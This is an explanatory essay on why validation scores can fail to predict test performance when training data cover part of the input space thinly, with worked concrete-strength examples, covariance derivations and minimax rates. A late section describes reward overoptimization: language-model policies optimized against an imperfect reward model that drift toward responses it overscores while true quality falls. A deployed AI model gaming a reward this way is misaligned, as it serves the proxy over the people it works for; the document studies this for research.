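# Why validation scores can fail to predict test performance when training data are sparse in part of the input space

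## What a validation score estimates

Supervised machine learning builds a predictor from examples. Each example pairs an input x (such as a list of measurements or a patient's record) with an output y (a number or a category). A training procedure adjusts a model f until f(x) is close to y on these examples. Developers usually try several types of model and, for each type, several values of its hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the depth of a decision tree. They then have to choose one of the trained models.

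Developers usually divide the data into three parts. They fit each candidate model to the training data, score it on validation data that were not used for fitting, and keep the model with the best score. Only then do they use the test data, to measure the chosen model's performance a final time.

Choosing the candidate model with the best validation score works well when the validation data contain the same mixture of inputs that the model will receive in use, but the two mixtures often differ. If some kind of input is rare in the validation data and common in use, the candidate with the best score can be the wrong choice.

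### Average loss and risk

A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) puts a number on how bad one prediction is. For a numerical output it might be the squared error; for a category, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of a model is its expected loss under a stated distribution P of inputs and outputs:

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) from P.

Nobody can compute the risk R_P(f) exactly, because P is unknown, but a developer can compute the average loss on n held-out examples from P. This average is an unbiased estimate of the risk, meaning that it is right on average over many possible held-out samples. Each held-out example is a fresh draw from P, so its expected loss is R_P(f), and the average has the same expectation. The estimate from a single sample is typically off by around s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the loss. For example, if a classifier's true accuracy is 80%,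 its measured accuracy on 400 examples has a standard error of two percentage points.

The argument needs the developer to have settled on f without looking at those examples. LORIA's *Estimating the risk with a test sample*, a teaching page from a French computer science laboratory, makes this a condition of a valid estimate: the data must stay out of the whole training procedure, including the tuning of hyperparameters. Validation data fail the condition by design, since their job is to choose. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true accuracy of 80% and make their mistakes independently. On 400 validation examples the best of them will score about 83.7% on average, and none of them is that good. (Real candidates share many of their mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller.)

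That bias is well known, and a fresh sample from the same distribution removes it. A fresh sample does not solve the problem of rare inputs, because that problem violates the argument's other premise, that the held-out examples come from the distribution on which the model will be used.

### Source and target

Concrete is a good example because it hardens slowly, and builders would rather predict its strength than wait to measure it. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Concrete Compressive Strength* (2007) is a public dataset of 1,030 specimens. Seven of its inputs are amounts of ingredients, such as cement, water and fly ash, and the eighth is the specimen's age, from 1 to 365 days. The output is the pressure the specimen withstands, in megapascals (MPa).

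Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, trained models on the specimens in this dataset aged up to 28 days and tested them on the 281 older ones. An engineer who has early test results and wants to know the long-term strength faces the same problem. The source distribution, here young concrete, supplies the training and ordinary validation data. The target distribution, here old concrete, is the one on which the model finally has to perform. A model has a risk on each distribution, the source risk R_S and the target risk R_T.

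Training used 525 of the 749 young specimens, which left 224 for a check on the source. For the median method among the eleven that always gave an answer, the root-mean-square prediction error was 3.6 times as large on old specimens as on the held-out young ones. The held-out average estimated the source risk, as intended, but the engineer needed the target risk.

A source and a target can differ in the distribution of inputs and in the relation of output to input. Under covariate shift, only the input distribution changes, so p_S(x) ≠ p_T(x) but p_S(y|x) = p_T(y|x). The concrete split is an example because a given mix at a given age is equally strong in both groups. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) point out in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* that cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn, is no longer unbiased even under this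 milder change.

Under conditional shift, the relation between the inputs and the output changes. Lawal and colleagues also give an example of this, using a low-cost air-quality sensor on an Italian city road. They trained on readings from before 1 December 2004 and tested on readings from the winter that followed. For any single input, at most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range, so the inputs looked ordinary. But cold weather and the ageing of the sensor had changed how its signal related to the true carbon monoxide level.

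Whether a shift is a covariate shift or a conditional shift depends on the model's inputs. If age is removed from the concrete data, the same split becomes a conditional shift, because the same ingredients then go with a higher strength in the target than in the source. A developer who assumes covariate shift therefore assumes that the model's inputs include every variable responsible for the shift.

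The support of a distribution is the part of the input space where it has nonzero probability. With the cut at 28 days, the source has no support among older specimens. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, cut the same dataset at 15 days for both training and validation, so they also chose their hyperparameters on young concrete. Ordinary neural networks then missed the roughly logarithmic growth of strength with age beyond the cut. Coverage is the degree to which source data fall where the target data lie. A sparse region is a part of the input space where the source has little probability and the target has much more.

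### Density ratio and effective sample size

The density ratio measures, at each input, how over- or under-represented that input is in the source:

w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x).

Suppose 80% of source specimens are young and 20% are old, while 40% of target specimens are young and 60% are old. Then w = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for a young specimen and w = 0.6/0.2 = 3 for an old one.

(The example treats each age band as uniform inside.) The ratio also goes by the name of importance weight, because weighting each source example by w makes the source sample stand in for the target. Weights have a price. When a few examples carry most of the weight, the average depends mainly on those few, and it becomes as noisy as an average over a much smaller sample. The effective sample size puts a figure on this:

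ESS = (Σw)² / Σw².

If 80 of 100 source specimens from the example have weight 0.5 and the other 20 have weight 3, then Σw = 100 and Σw² = 200. The effective sample size (ESS) is therefore (Σw)²/Σw² = 10,000/200 = 50.

RDocumentation's *ESS*, the manual page for a function in the statistical language R, describes the result as the size of an unweighted sample with about the same precision. Multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the result unchanged, according to the page, so w only needs to be correct up to a constant factor. The match in precision is approximate because the formula uses the weights but not the losses. If a model's loss varies especially widely among old specimens, 50 is too high.

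Lawal and colleagues also made a milder version of the concrete shift, in which source and target both include all ages but most old specimens are in the target. They assigned specimens by a known rule, so the ratio is exactly proportional to exp(1.5z), where z is the logarithm of age in standard deviations from its mean. A specimen one standard deviation older than another therefore gets about 4.5 times the weight. With these weights, the source specimens they held back to set the width of their prediction intervals had an effective sample size of 28.

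### Many source points, few, or none

How much we can learn about a sparse region from the source data depends on the number of source points in that region, as well as their share of the source data.

If 2,000 of 10,000 validation specimens are old, the overall score mixes young and old concrete in the wrong proportion for the target, but there are enough old specimens to score separately. Training can also succeed on old concrete. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, describe a simulation in which a flexible disease classifier generalises well, without any correction, to target patients who are older than its source patients.

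If two of 100 specimens are old and the target is the same as before, the weight of an old specimen rises to 30 and the effective sample size falls to about 5.5. One unusual specimen can then greatly change any estimate of how well the model performs on old concrete. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) makes the general point that when the weights are heavy-tailed, a small subset of source samples dominates the average and the effective sample size collapses. More data of the same kind would help. The weight would stay at 30, but 2% of 100,000 specimens is 2,000 old ones.

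If the source data contain no old specimens, collecting more of the same data does not help. The denominator of the density ratio is zero at those ages, and weighting young specimens cannot provide information about what happens at 90 days. The model's predictions there depend on its form (a tree predicts a constant, and a linear model extends its straight line), and the validation losses cannot be used to check whether that form is right.

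The effective sample size does not reveal whether the source lacks data in part of the target's input space. On the concrete data, with weights that Lawal and colleagues estimated from the inputs, it was higher under the hard cut at 28 days (60) than under the gentle shift (38), even though the hard cut leaves no old specimens in the source. The calculation sums over source points only, so it leaves out any target probability in a region with no source points. A developer has to check for missing support separately, and checking the range of each input may not be enough, because a specimen can have an ordinary age and an ordinary water content in a combination that the source never contains.

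### Predicting the level and predicting the order

People use validation scores to estimate how well a model will do on the target (level) and which candidate will do best there (order). Suppose two models have mean errors of 5 and 6 MPa on validation data and 9 and 10 MPa on the target. The validation scores greatly underestimate the level of error but give the correct order, so a developer who only has to choose between the models still chooses the better one. If the target errors were 12 and 10 MPa instead, the order would be reversed, which is called a rank reversal, and the developer would choose the worse model.

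Under covariate shift, and provided the source's support includes the target's, the error in level has a simple form:

R_T(f) − R_S(f) = Cov_S(w, ℓ_f),

the covariance, over source data, between the density ratio and the model's loss. (It follows from R_T(f) = E_S[w·ℓ_f] and E_S[w] = 1.) A validation score flatters a model whose losses are high where w is high. For two models f and g the same algebra gives

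R_T(f) − R_T(g) = R_S(f) − R_S(g) + Cov_S(w, ℓ_f − ℓ_g).

Difficulty that the sparse region poses equally to both models cancels out of the last term. The ranking changes only if the model that leads on the source does worse than the other in the sparse region by enough to outweigh that lead. Validation scores therefore often predict the ranking of models more reliably than the level of their test performance, but the predicted ranking can be wrong without warning when two models are close.

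The tutorial *Covariate shift*, on the website of the machine-learning researcher Gaël Varoquaux, gives an example of predicting sepsis in intensive-care patients. Most patients in the source population reached intensive care after a long stay on a ward, while most in the target population went there immediately. Both populations include the full range of delays. Sepsis is especially common among immediate admissions, but a linear model fitted mainly to long delays predicted that risk falls as the delay shortens, so it gave these patients the lowest risks. A gradient-boosting model, which adds up many small decision trees, captured their higher risk.

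The tutorial scores both models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it; 0.5 is chance. The linear model's AUC fell from 0.592 on held-out source patients to 0.496 on the target, while the boosted model's fell from 0.601 to 0.576. The linear model's source score was therefore a poor guide to its target score. The boosted model ranked first on both datasets, but its lead was only 0.009 on source data, less than its scores vary from run to run, compared with 0.080 on the target. A developer who preferred the linear model for its simplicity could have treated the validation result as a tie.

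*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that rankings of image classifiers largely agree from one dataset to another, while their accuracies do not. In one of its examples, though, researchers trained every architecture from scratch on the new dataset. That tests whether the better architectures are still better after retraining, which is a easier condition to meet than a model trained on the source data keeping its lead on target data that its training set barely covers.

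Lawal and colleagues ran a test closer to the developer's problem. For eight methods on seven engineering datasets, with five random seeds each, they chose hyperparameters on source validation data and checked whether the gain over the default settings reappeared on test data. They scored prediction intervals, penalising wide intervals and those that missed the true value, so the result may not carry over to plain accuracy. The rank correlation between validation gain and test gain was 0.33 on fresh source data, 0.40 under the gentle shift and 0.04 under the hard shift. The baseline for comparison is 0.33 rather than 1, because gains from tuning are noisy even without a shift. Validation therefore predicted test gains as well under the gentle shift as it did on fresh source data. Under the hard shift, the tuned model beat the default in 49% of cases.

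## How a better average can hide a worse region

An average over source data weights each kind of input by how often it occurs in the source. If old concrete makes up 2% of the validation data, misclassifying every old specimen lowers validation accuracy by only two percentage points. If 40% of the target specimens are old, the same errors lower target accuracy by 40 points.

### The gap as a covariance

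The covariance formula for the gap between target and source risk has a short derivation. Write L_f(x) for the expected loss of model f at input x. The relation of output to input is the same in both distributions, so L_f is too, and the target risk is its average over target inputs. Multiplying and dividing by p_S(x) turns this into a weighted average over source inputs:

R_T(f) = ∫ L_f(x) p_T(x) dx = ∫ L_f(x) w(x) p_S(x) dx = E_S[w·ℓ_f].

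*Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) credits this step to Shimodaira (2000). The weights average to 1 over the source, because E_S[w] = ∫ p_T(x) dx = 1, so the source risk E_S[ℓ_f] equals E_S[w]·E_S[ℓ_f]. Subtracting it from the target risk E_S[w·ℓ_f] gives E_S[w·ℓ_f] − E_S[w]·E_S[ℓ_f], which is the covariance of w and ℓ_f over the source.

The gap between test and validation loss is the covariance between the weights and the loss, which equals their correlation multiplied by their standard deviations. If a model's loss is the same everywhere, the loss has zero standard deviation and there is no gap, however large the shift. The standard deviation of the weights is about √(n/ESS − 1), where n is the number of source points and ESS is the effective sample size, so the ESS limits the gap. When the ESS is half of n, the weights have a standard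 deviation of about 1, and the gap cannot exceed about one standard deviation of the loss.

Dividing by p_S(x) is impossible where the source has no support. Let τ be the share of target inputs that fall in such places, and m_f the model's mean loss on them. The weights then average 1 − τ, and the gap gains a term:

R_T(f) − R_S(f) = Cov_S(w, ℓ_f) + τ·(m_f − R_S(f)).

In the hard concrete split of Lawal and colleagues, τ = 1, so the covariance is zero and the whole gap comes from the extra term. Source data provide no information about m_f without a further assumption about how the loss behaves there. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) therefore lists sufficient overlap of the supports among the assumptions needed to compute target risk from source data.

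For conditional shift, *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) writes the target risk with the ratio of joint densities, p_T(x, y)/p_S(x, y), in place of w(x). The covariance formula still holds with that ratio, but the problem is harder because estimating the ratio generally requires target labels.

### Two regions and a reversal

Suppose a classifier predicts whether a concrete specimen will pass a strength test. Young specimens form the common region and old ones the sparse region. A developer trains a new model that does better than the previous one on young concrete but much worse on old concrete, perhaps because the training data included so few old specimens.

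| | Share of source | Share of target | Old model's error | New model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common region | 98% | 60% | 10% | 8% |
| Sparse region | 2% | 40% | 20% | 45% |
| Average over source | | | 10.2% | 8.7% |
| Average over target | | | 14.0% | 22.8% |

The developer sees validation error fall from 10.2% to 8.7% and adopts the new model. On the target, error rises from 14.0% to 22.8%.

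With two regions, the covariance reduces to the change in the sparse region's share (0.38) times the difference in error between the regions. The gap is therefore 0.38 × 10 = 3.8 points for the old model and 0.38 × 37 = 14.1 points for the new one, as in the table.

For the general condition, let p and q be the sparse region's shares of the source and the target. Let a be the fall in error in the common region and b the rise in error in the sparse region, both positive. The new model's source risk is lower by (1 − p)a − pb, and its target risk is higher by qb − (1 − q)a. Both quantities are positive, and the ranking reverses, exactly when

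p/(1 − p) < a/b < q/(1 − q).

Here a/b = 2/25 = 0.08, which is between 0.02 and 0.67. This range is so wide that validation gives almost no protection. If the new model gains two points on young concrete, it is worse on the target once its error on old concrete rises by more than three points. The validation score would get worse only if that error rose by more than 98 points, but it can rise by at most 80 because the old model already gets 20% of old specimens wrong. Even a new model that got every old specimen wrong would have the better validation score, with an error of 9.8%.

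The target doesn't have to differ much from the source for the new model to be worse. With these error rates, it is worse whenever old specimens make up more than 7.4% of the target.

The same inequalities describe the opposite mistake. A developer who already uses the new model and considers going back to the old one would see validation error rise by 1.5 points and reject the switch, even though it would cut target error by 8.8 points.

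If one model is at least as good as the other in both regions, no choice of p and q can rank it lower, so a reversal requires each model to be better in one region. With more than two regions, or with inputs that vary continuously, the ranking depends on the difference between the two models' losses at each input. *Efficient and Multiply Robust Risk Estimation under General Forms of Dataset Shift* (2023) uses this difference as a loss function, so comparing two models becomes estimating a single risk. The ranking reverses when that risk has opposite signs on the source and the target.

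*On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2016) points out that the hyperparameter value with the lowest source risk may not have the lowest target risk, so more validation data from the source would not help a developer who looks only at the average.

### Scoring the regions separately

In the concrete example, the developer could have caught the mistake by scoring old specimens separately. This is easy when one known variable, such as age, defines the sparse region. When many inputs change together, the developer can instead split the specimens by density ratio, with the threshold at w(x) = 1.

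Bayram and Ahmed (2023) divided simulated data this way in *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift*. They drew 20,000 training points from a standard normal distribution, labelled them by a known rule, and moved, stretched or rotated the distribution to produce test data. In one experiment, they moved a two-dimensional distribution by three standard deviations along one axis. The training and test densities are then equal at 1.5 on that axis, halfway between their centres, and the region beyond that line holds about 7% of the training distribution and 93% of the test distribution.

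Accuracy in that test dropped by 8.7% for logistic regression, which separates the classes with a straight line even though the true boundary is curved. It dropped by only 0.1% for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Even 7% of 20,000 points is more than 1,300 examples, enough for a flexible model to learn from. In four dimensions, the random forest lost its advantage, and most of the drops exceeded 25%. Bayram and Ahmed conclude that the models are strongly biased towards the region where training inputs are dense.

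A cut at w = 1 is coarse because it groups an input that is slightly more common in the target with one that is 50 times as common. It also cannot separate the reasons for a high loss. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits a drop in performance into three parts: a larger share of hard inputs that were already common in the training data, a changed relation between input and output, and poor performance on inputs that were rare or absent in the training data. The distinction matters because a model can predict poorly for old concrete even after training on many old specimens, in which case collecting more of them may help little.

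### Ten points in the sparse region

Separate scores are reliable only if each region has enough validation points. In the example, about 10 of the 500 validation specimens will be old, and most samples will have between 4 and 16. If the old model's true error rate on old concrete is 20%, the rate measured on 10 specimens has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/10) = 0.126, or nearly 13 percentage points. For the new model, whose true error rate is 45%, the standard error is nearly 16 points. If the two models make mistakes independently, the new one will make no more mistakes than the old one on those 10 specimens about one time in six.

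Getting the old model's standard error down to two points would take 400 old specimens, and therefore 20,000 validation specimens at the source's rate.

A developer who only wants to detect the damage needs far fewer specimens. If mistakes are independent, the 25-point rise in error is twice its standard error with about 26 old specimens, which requires about 1,300 validation specimens in all. The new model's overall lead of 1.5 points needs about 3,200 validation specimens to reach the same threshold. So by the time the developer has good evidence that the new model is better on average, the same data contain better evidence that it is worse on old concrete, but the average hides it.

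### Candidates with equal scores

Developers often have dozens of candidates with nearly the same validation score. In the example, if two models differ only on old concrete, by 25 points, their source risks differ by half a point and their target risks by 10 points. Candidates with nearly equal validation scores can therefore have very different target risks, and choosing among them by validation score leaves performance in the sparse region to chance.

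D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many predictors with similar risk on held-out source data. They contrast this with a structural conflict, in which the model with the lowest source risk has to rely on something that fails on the target data. Identically trained models would then share the same fault, rather than having different faults as they do under underspecification.

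The simplest case is a simulated epidemic. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Many pairs of β and D give the same growth rate and fit the early data equally well, but predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. The pair that the fitting procedure returns depends on where its search started.

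A genetic example from D'Amour and colleagues is closer to the problem of sparse training data. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a model that predicts a trait can use any one of a group. The researchers built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure that differed in which variant represented each group. All did about equally well on held-out British participants. Their scores varied much more on participants the study classed as non-British, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135. The likely reason is that variants that occur together in one population can occur separately in another, and the training data contained few people in whom they occurred separately.

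The team also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made in training. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary validation images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Validation accuracy did not reliably predict how the copies ranked on any of the corruptions tested.

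These corruptions were at the highest intensity, and results varied less on a more natural test. On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings, the standard deviation was only 0.2 points. It was 0.5 points for 30 copies of a larger network, and validation accuracy did partly predict their order, with a rank correlation of 0.47.

Ten copies of a model for diabetic eye disease varied more in performance on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. The test set for that camera type had only 287 images, but sampling noise was unlikely to explain the extra variation (p = 0.007).

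*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) adapted a speech-recognition model with 460 hours of clean audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech, using six random seeds. Across seeds, the word error rate differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out LibriSpeech recordings but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, which has a much wider range of speakers. The seed with the best LibriSpeech score had the worst Common Voice score. With a model four times the size and three seeds, the ranges were 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 on Common Voice.

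They also compared how much differences in error between groups of speakers depended on the seed and on a design choice, how far the model compresses the audio. The seed mattered more in 23 of 30 comparisons with 460 hours of clean speech, but in 6 of 30 after they added 500 hours of more varied recordings. Increasing the clean speech from 100 to 460 hours had increased the seed's effect. This suggests that variety matters more than quantity, though a direct test of the two was inconclusive.

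*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) tests whether random seeds that produce high-scoring models on one test set also do so on a second. A model's score is the share of images for which small changes to the image provably cannot change the model's answer. The correlation between scores on the two test sets never fell below 96.6% for handwritten digits, but it fell as low as 31.1% for images of frost on Mars.

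Other evidence suggests that seeds often matter little. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared fifty training runs of language models and found that accuracy on general benchmarks was mostly consistent across seeds for models of the same size. The two outlier runs had sudden spikes in their training loss, so a developer could have spotted them without target data. But the models learned from broad collections of text, and the benchmarks may not have tested regions that the text barely covered.

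Where the random seed does affect results, comparing single runs is risky. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds variation between seeds to a statistical test used in medical imaging, and shows by simulation that claiming one method beats another then requires stronger evidence.

### When using the model creates the shift

So far we have treated the sparse region's share of the target, q, as independent of the model, but it can depend on the model. Suppose an engineer designs concrete by generating many mixes and choosing the one with the highest predicted strength. This search favours mixes whose strength the model overestimates, and large overestimates are most likely where data are sparse.

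Suppose 2% of the random mixes lie in a region where the model overestimates strength so badly that it ranks all of them above every other mix. If the engineer picks the mix with the highest predicted strength from N random mixes, that mix lies in the region with probability q = 1 − 0.98^N. This is 2% for N = 1, 64% for N = 50 and 98% for N = 200. The model's error on randomly chosen held-out mixes is the same for every N.

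*Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) describes the same effect in wing design. To avoid it, the paper excludes designs too far from their 20 nearest neighbours in the training data. But the best designs usually lie in the tail of the data, as *Design-Bench* (2022) points out, so an optimiser that stays very close to the data may never find them. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) instead trains the model not to overestimate designs just outside the data. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) still treats poor coverage of the high-value region as the key difficulty.

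Large errors are not always harmful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that equals the true value plus a constant. However large the constant, the score still ranks every option correctly. Error does harm when it is larger for the options that optimisation selects, which is again a covariance between error and density ratio.

Developers of language models meet this problem when they train a reward model on people's comparisons of responses and use its scores in place of human judgement. The scores are used to improve a policy, which is the language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses. Developers usually validate the reward model on responses collected beforehand, but they rely on it to score the responses that the improved policy produces. A policy's regret is how far its true reward falls short of the best available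 policy's. An error-regret mismatch occurs when the reward model has a low error on its validation data but the policy trained with it has a high regret.

A reward model can have a small average error and still lead to a policy with high regret. Suppose a reward model scores every response correctly except for some worthless ones, which it scores 1 instead of 0, and the best response has a true reward of 0.9. If the original policy produces the worthless responses once in 10,000 times, the mean squared error under that policy is 0.0001. A policy that fully maximises the reward model's score produces only worthless responses, so its regret is 0.9.

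A low enough validation error rules this out. If every possible response has probability at least p_min in the validation distribution, and the mean squared error is below p_min·δ², then the error on any single response is below δ and the regret is below 2δ. But there are so many possible responses, and p_min is therefore so small, that no realistic validation error would meet this condition.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower bound on regret from the reward model's error. Here ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the original policy's responses, and C is the average, over a good policy's responses, of the density ratio w between the good policy and the original one. (C equals E[w²] under the original policy, so n of its responses have an effective sample size of about n/C.) For any way of using the reward model, there are problems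 on which the regret is at least ¼√(C·ε²). When the original policy covers good responses thinly, C is large, and the same validation error allows more regret.

They also study best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. One term in their bound on its regret shrinks in proportion to C/N, because more draws make a good response more likely. Another grows as √(N·ε²), because more draws also produce more responses that the reward model scores too highly. In an experiment on school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with N and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that if rewards have no upper limit, regret can be arbitrarily large even as the reward model's error in comparing pairs of responses goes to zero.

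Training a policy against a reward model produces a similar curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gao and colleagues (2023) used a fixed reward model in place of human judges. True reward, as measured by that model, rose and then declined as the policy moved away from its starting point. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern for medical questions, with lists of grading criteria as the reward. The score on a separate, harder test peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the training score kept rising and reached 72%.

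Even a rise in the true average score can hide worse performance in one region. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robots trained with visual reward models, found cases where the robot completed its task more often while one kind of failure also became more common.

Validation accuracy still helps somewhat in choosing between reward models. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained 10 reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, then treated each in turn as the true reward and the others as imperfect copies. They compared each copy's accuracy with the share of the attainable improvement that a policy achieved by optimising against it, a measure adapted from the definition of regret in Fluri and colleagues (2024) and other earlier work. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, which pushes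 the policy further from its starting point. Yet reward models with similar accuracy often led to quite different regret.

Wen and colleagues found that taking test responses only from the model they were about to optimise did not consistently improve the correlation between accuracy and the outcome, although *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on other models' responses may mislead. The quality of the responses mattered more. For reinforcement learning, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the test compared very good responses with middling ones, which the reward model has to tell apart once the policy has improved.

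Reward models can also be underspecified. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) reports that reward models which perform alike on ordinary held-out data can give very different rewards once a policy is optimised against them. Averaging several reward models reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the models shared some errors. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes a set of small reward models in which the one with the highest validation loss held up under optimisation, while others with lower losses did not.

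## How thin coverage slows learning

A model tends to make large errors in a sparse region because few training points lie there. Collecting more source data reduces these errors, but test error can fall much more slowly than validation error. In the worked example below, a hundredfold increase in data cuts one part of the validation error by a factor of about 22 and the same part of the test error by a factor of about 3.

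### Local error depends on nearby points

The effect is easiest to follow in k-nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts a specimen's strength by averaging the measured strengths of the k training specimens most similar to it. If the noise in each measurement has variance σ², the noise in the average has variance σ²/k. The neighbours also differ from the specimen, so their average is biased. A larger k reduces the variance but brings in more distant neighbours, which increases the bias. A kernel average, which gives more weight to closer points, has the same trade-off.

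The size of the bias depends on how quickly the true function f can change. A common assumption is the Hölder condition, |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖^β, with β between 0 and 1. With β = 1 it simply limits the slope of f. If there are n source points with density p(x) near x, and d inputs, then about n·p(x)·r^d points lie within a small distance r of x. The k nearest points therefore lie within a distance of about (k/(n·p(x)))^(1/d). Leaving out constants, the squared error at x is at most

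1/k + (k/(n·p(x)))^(2β/d),

where 1/k is the variance and the other term is the squared bias. The two are equal when k = (n·p(x))^(2β/(2β+d)), and the error is then about

(n·p(x))^(−2β/(2β+d)).

With one input and β = 1, the error scales as n·p(x) to the power −2/3. Where n·p(x) is 1,000, the best k is 100 and the error is about 0.01. Where n·p(x) is 8, the best k is 4 and the error is about 0.25. Those 4 neighbours are spread over five times the distance of the 100.

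Since n and p(x) appear only as a product, a region with 1/125 of the density needs 125 times as much data to reach the same error. That factor stays the same as n grows, and at any given input, a hundredfold increase in n eventually cuts the error bound 22-fold, whether the density there is high or low.

The same is true of the average over the target if the density ratio w has an upper limit. In the two-region example, w is at most 0.40/0.02 = 20, so the part of the error that comes from not knowing f is at most 20 times as large on the target as on the source. It therefore shrinks at least as fast on the target as on the source, up to that constant factor. The rate itself can get worse only if w has no upper limit, which happens when the target has a sufficiently heavier tail than the source.

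### The transfer function

Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, measures thin coverage with a transfer function:

T(P, Q, γ) = E_Q[p(X)^−γ].

Here P and Q are the source and target distributions of the inputs, p is the source density, and γ ≥ 0. T is the average of p(x)^(−γ) over inputs x drawn from Q. It is large if target inputs often fall where the source density is low. At γ = 0, T equals 1. As γ grows, the places with the thinnest coverage count for more, and T may become infinite.

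The integrability index γ* is the value of γ below which T is finite and above which T is infinite. A high index means good coverage.

The theorem concerns excess error, which is the mean squared difference between the prediction and f(x), averaged over target inputs. (The test risk is this plus the variance of the noise.) With n labelled source points and no labelled target points, a nearest-neighbour method that adjusts k to the local density achieves an excess error of about

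n^(−min(γ*, 2β/(2β+d))),

up to logarithmic factors. Zamolodtchikov also proves a matching lower bound: no method has a better rate in the worst case over functions and input distributions with the same index. Rates of this kind are called minimax rates. The exponent 2β/(2β+d) is the ordinary one for learning without a shift, and γ* takes over when it is smaller.

The theorem assumes covariate shift, noise that is independent of the input and rarely extreme, and a bounded f that satisfies the Hölder condition. Both densities must also be bounded and satisfy a local mass condition. This condition requires that, for every x in the support and every r up to 1, the probability within distance r of x is p(x)·r^d up to a constant factor. Uniform, exponential and Pareto distributions meet it, but Gaussian distributions do not, because far from the centre their density changes too much within one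 unit of distance.

### A Pareto example

Suppose the input is a single number x ≥ 0, with source density 3/(1+x)⁴ and target density 1/(1+x)². These are Pareto distributions, whose tails fall as a power of x. Only 0.1% of source inputs are above x = 9, compared with 10% of target inputs.

The transfer function is

T(P, Q, γ) = 3^−γ ∫ (1+x)^(4γ−2) dx,

which is finite only if 4γ − 2 < −1, so γ* = 1/4. If the test inputs come from the source instead, 4γ − 4 replaces 4γ − 2 and γ* = 3/4.

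With β = 1, the ordinary exponent is 2/3. The source's index on itself is higher, at 3/4, so the excess validation error falls at the ordinary rate of n^(−2/3). The index on the target is lower than 2/3, so the excess test error falls as n^(−1/4). The following figures are calculated from the theorem for worst-case functions, with all constants set to 1 and logarithms left out.

| Source points | Excess validation error | Excess test error |
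|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.0022 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.032 |

Each hundredfold increase in data divides the excess validation error by about 22 and the excess test error by about 3. Halving the excess validation error takes 2.8 times as much data, while halving the excess test error takes 16 times as much.

The test error falls slowly because source points are always too sparse in part of the tail to pin down the function there. With 10,000 source points, n·p(x) drops below 1 at about x = 12, so a typical input beyond that point has no source point within about one unit. Only 0.04% of source inputs lie beyond x = 12, but 7.6% of target inputs do. With a million source points, the boundary moves out to about x = 41, which still leaves 2.4% of target inputs beyond it. A bounded function with a limited slope can take almost any of its allowed values past the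 boundary, so no method can predict it reliably there.

With a noise variance of 1, increasing the training set from 10,000 to a million points would lower the test risk from 1.10 to 1.03. The validation score, which includes the noise, would fall only from 1.0022 to 1.0001, so a developer watching it could easily conclude that the model has nothing left to learn.

A heavier tail in the target does not always slow learning. When the source and target are both exponential, Zamolodtchikov shows that γ* is the source's mean divided by the target's mean. With d = β = 1, the worst-case rate stays at n^(−2/3) until the target's mean is more than 1.5 times the source's.

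### Tuning to the source

The method in the theorem uses a different k in different places, but ordinary nearest-neighbour regression uses one k everywhere, and developers usually choose it by validation score. *Transfer Learning under Covariate Shift* (Zamolodtchikov and Hang, 2024) shows that the exponent for this simpler method is min(γ*/(γ*+1), 2β/(2β+d)) if k grows as n raised to that exponent.

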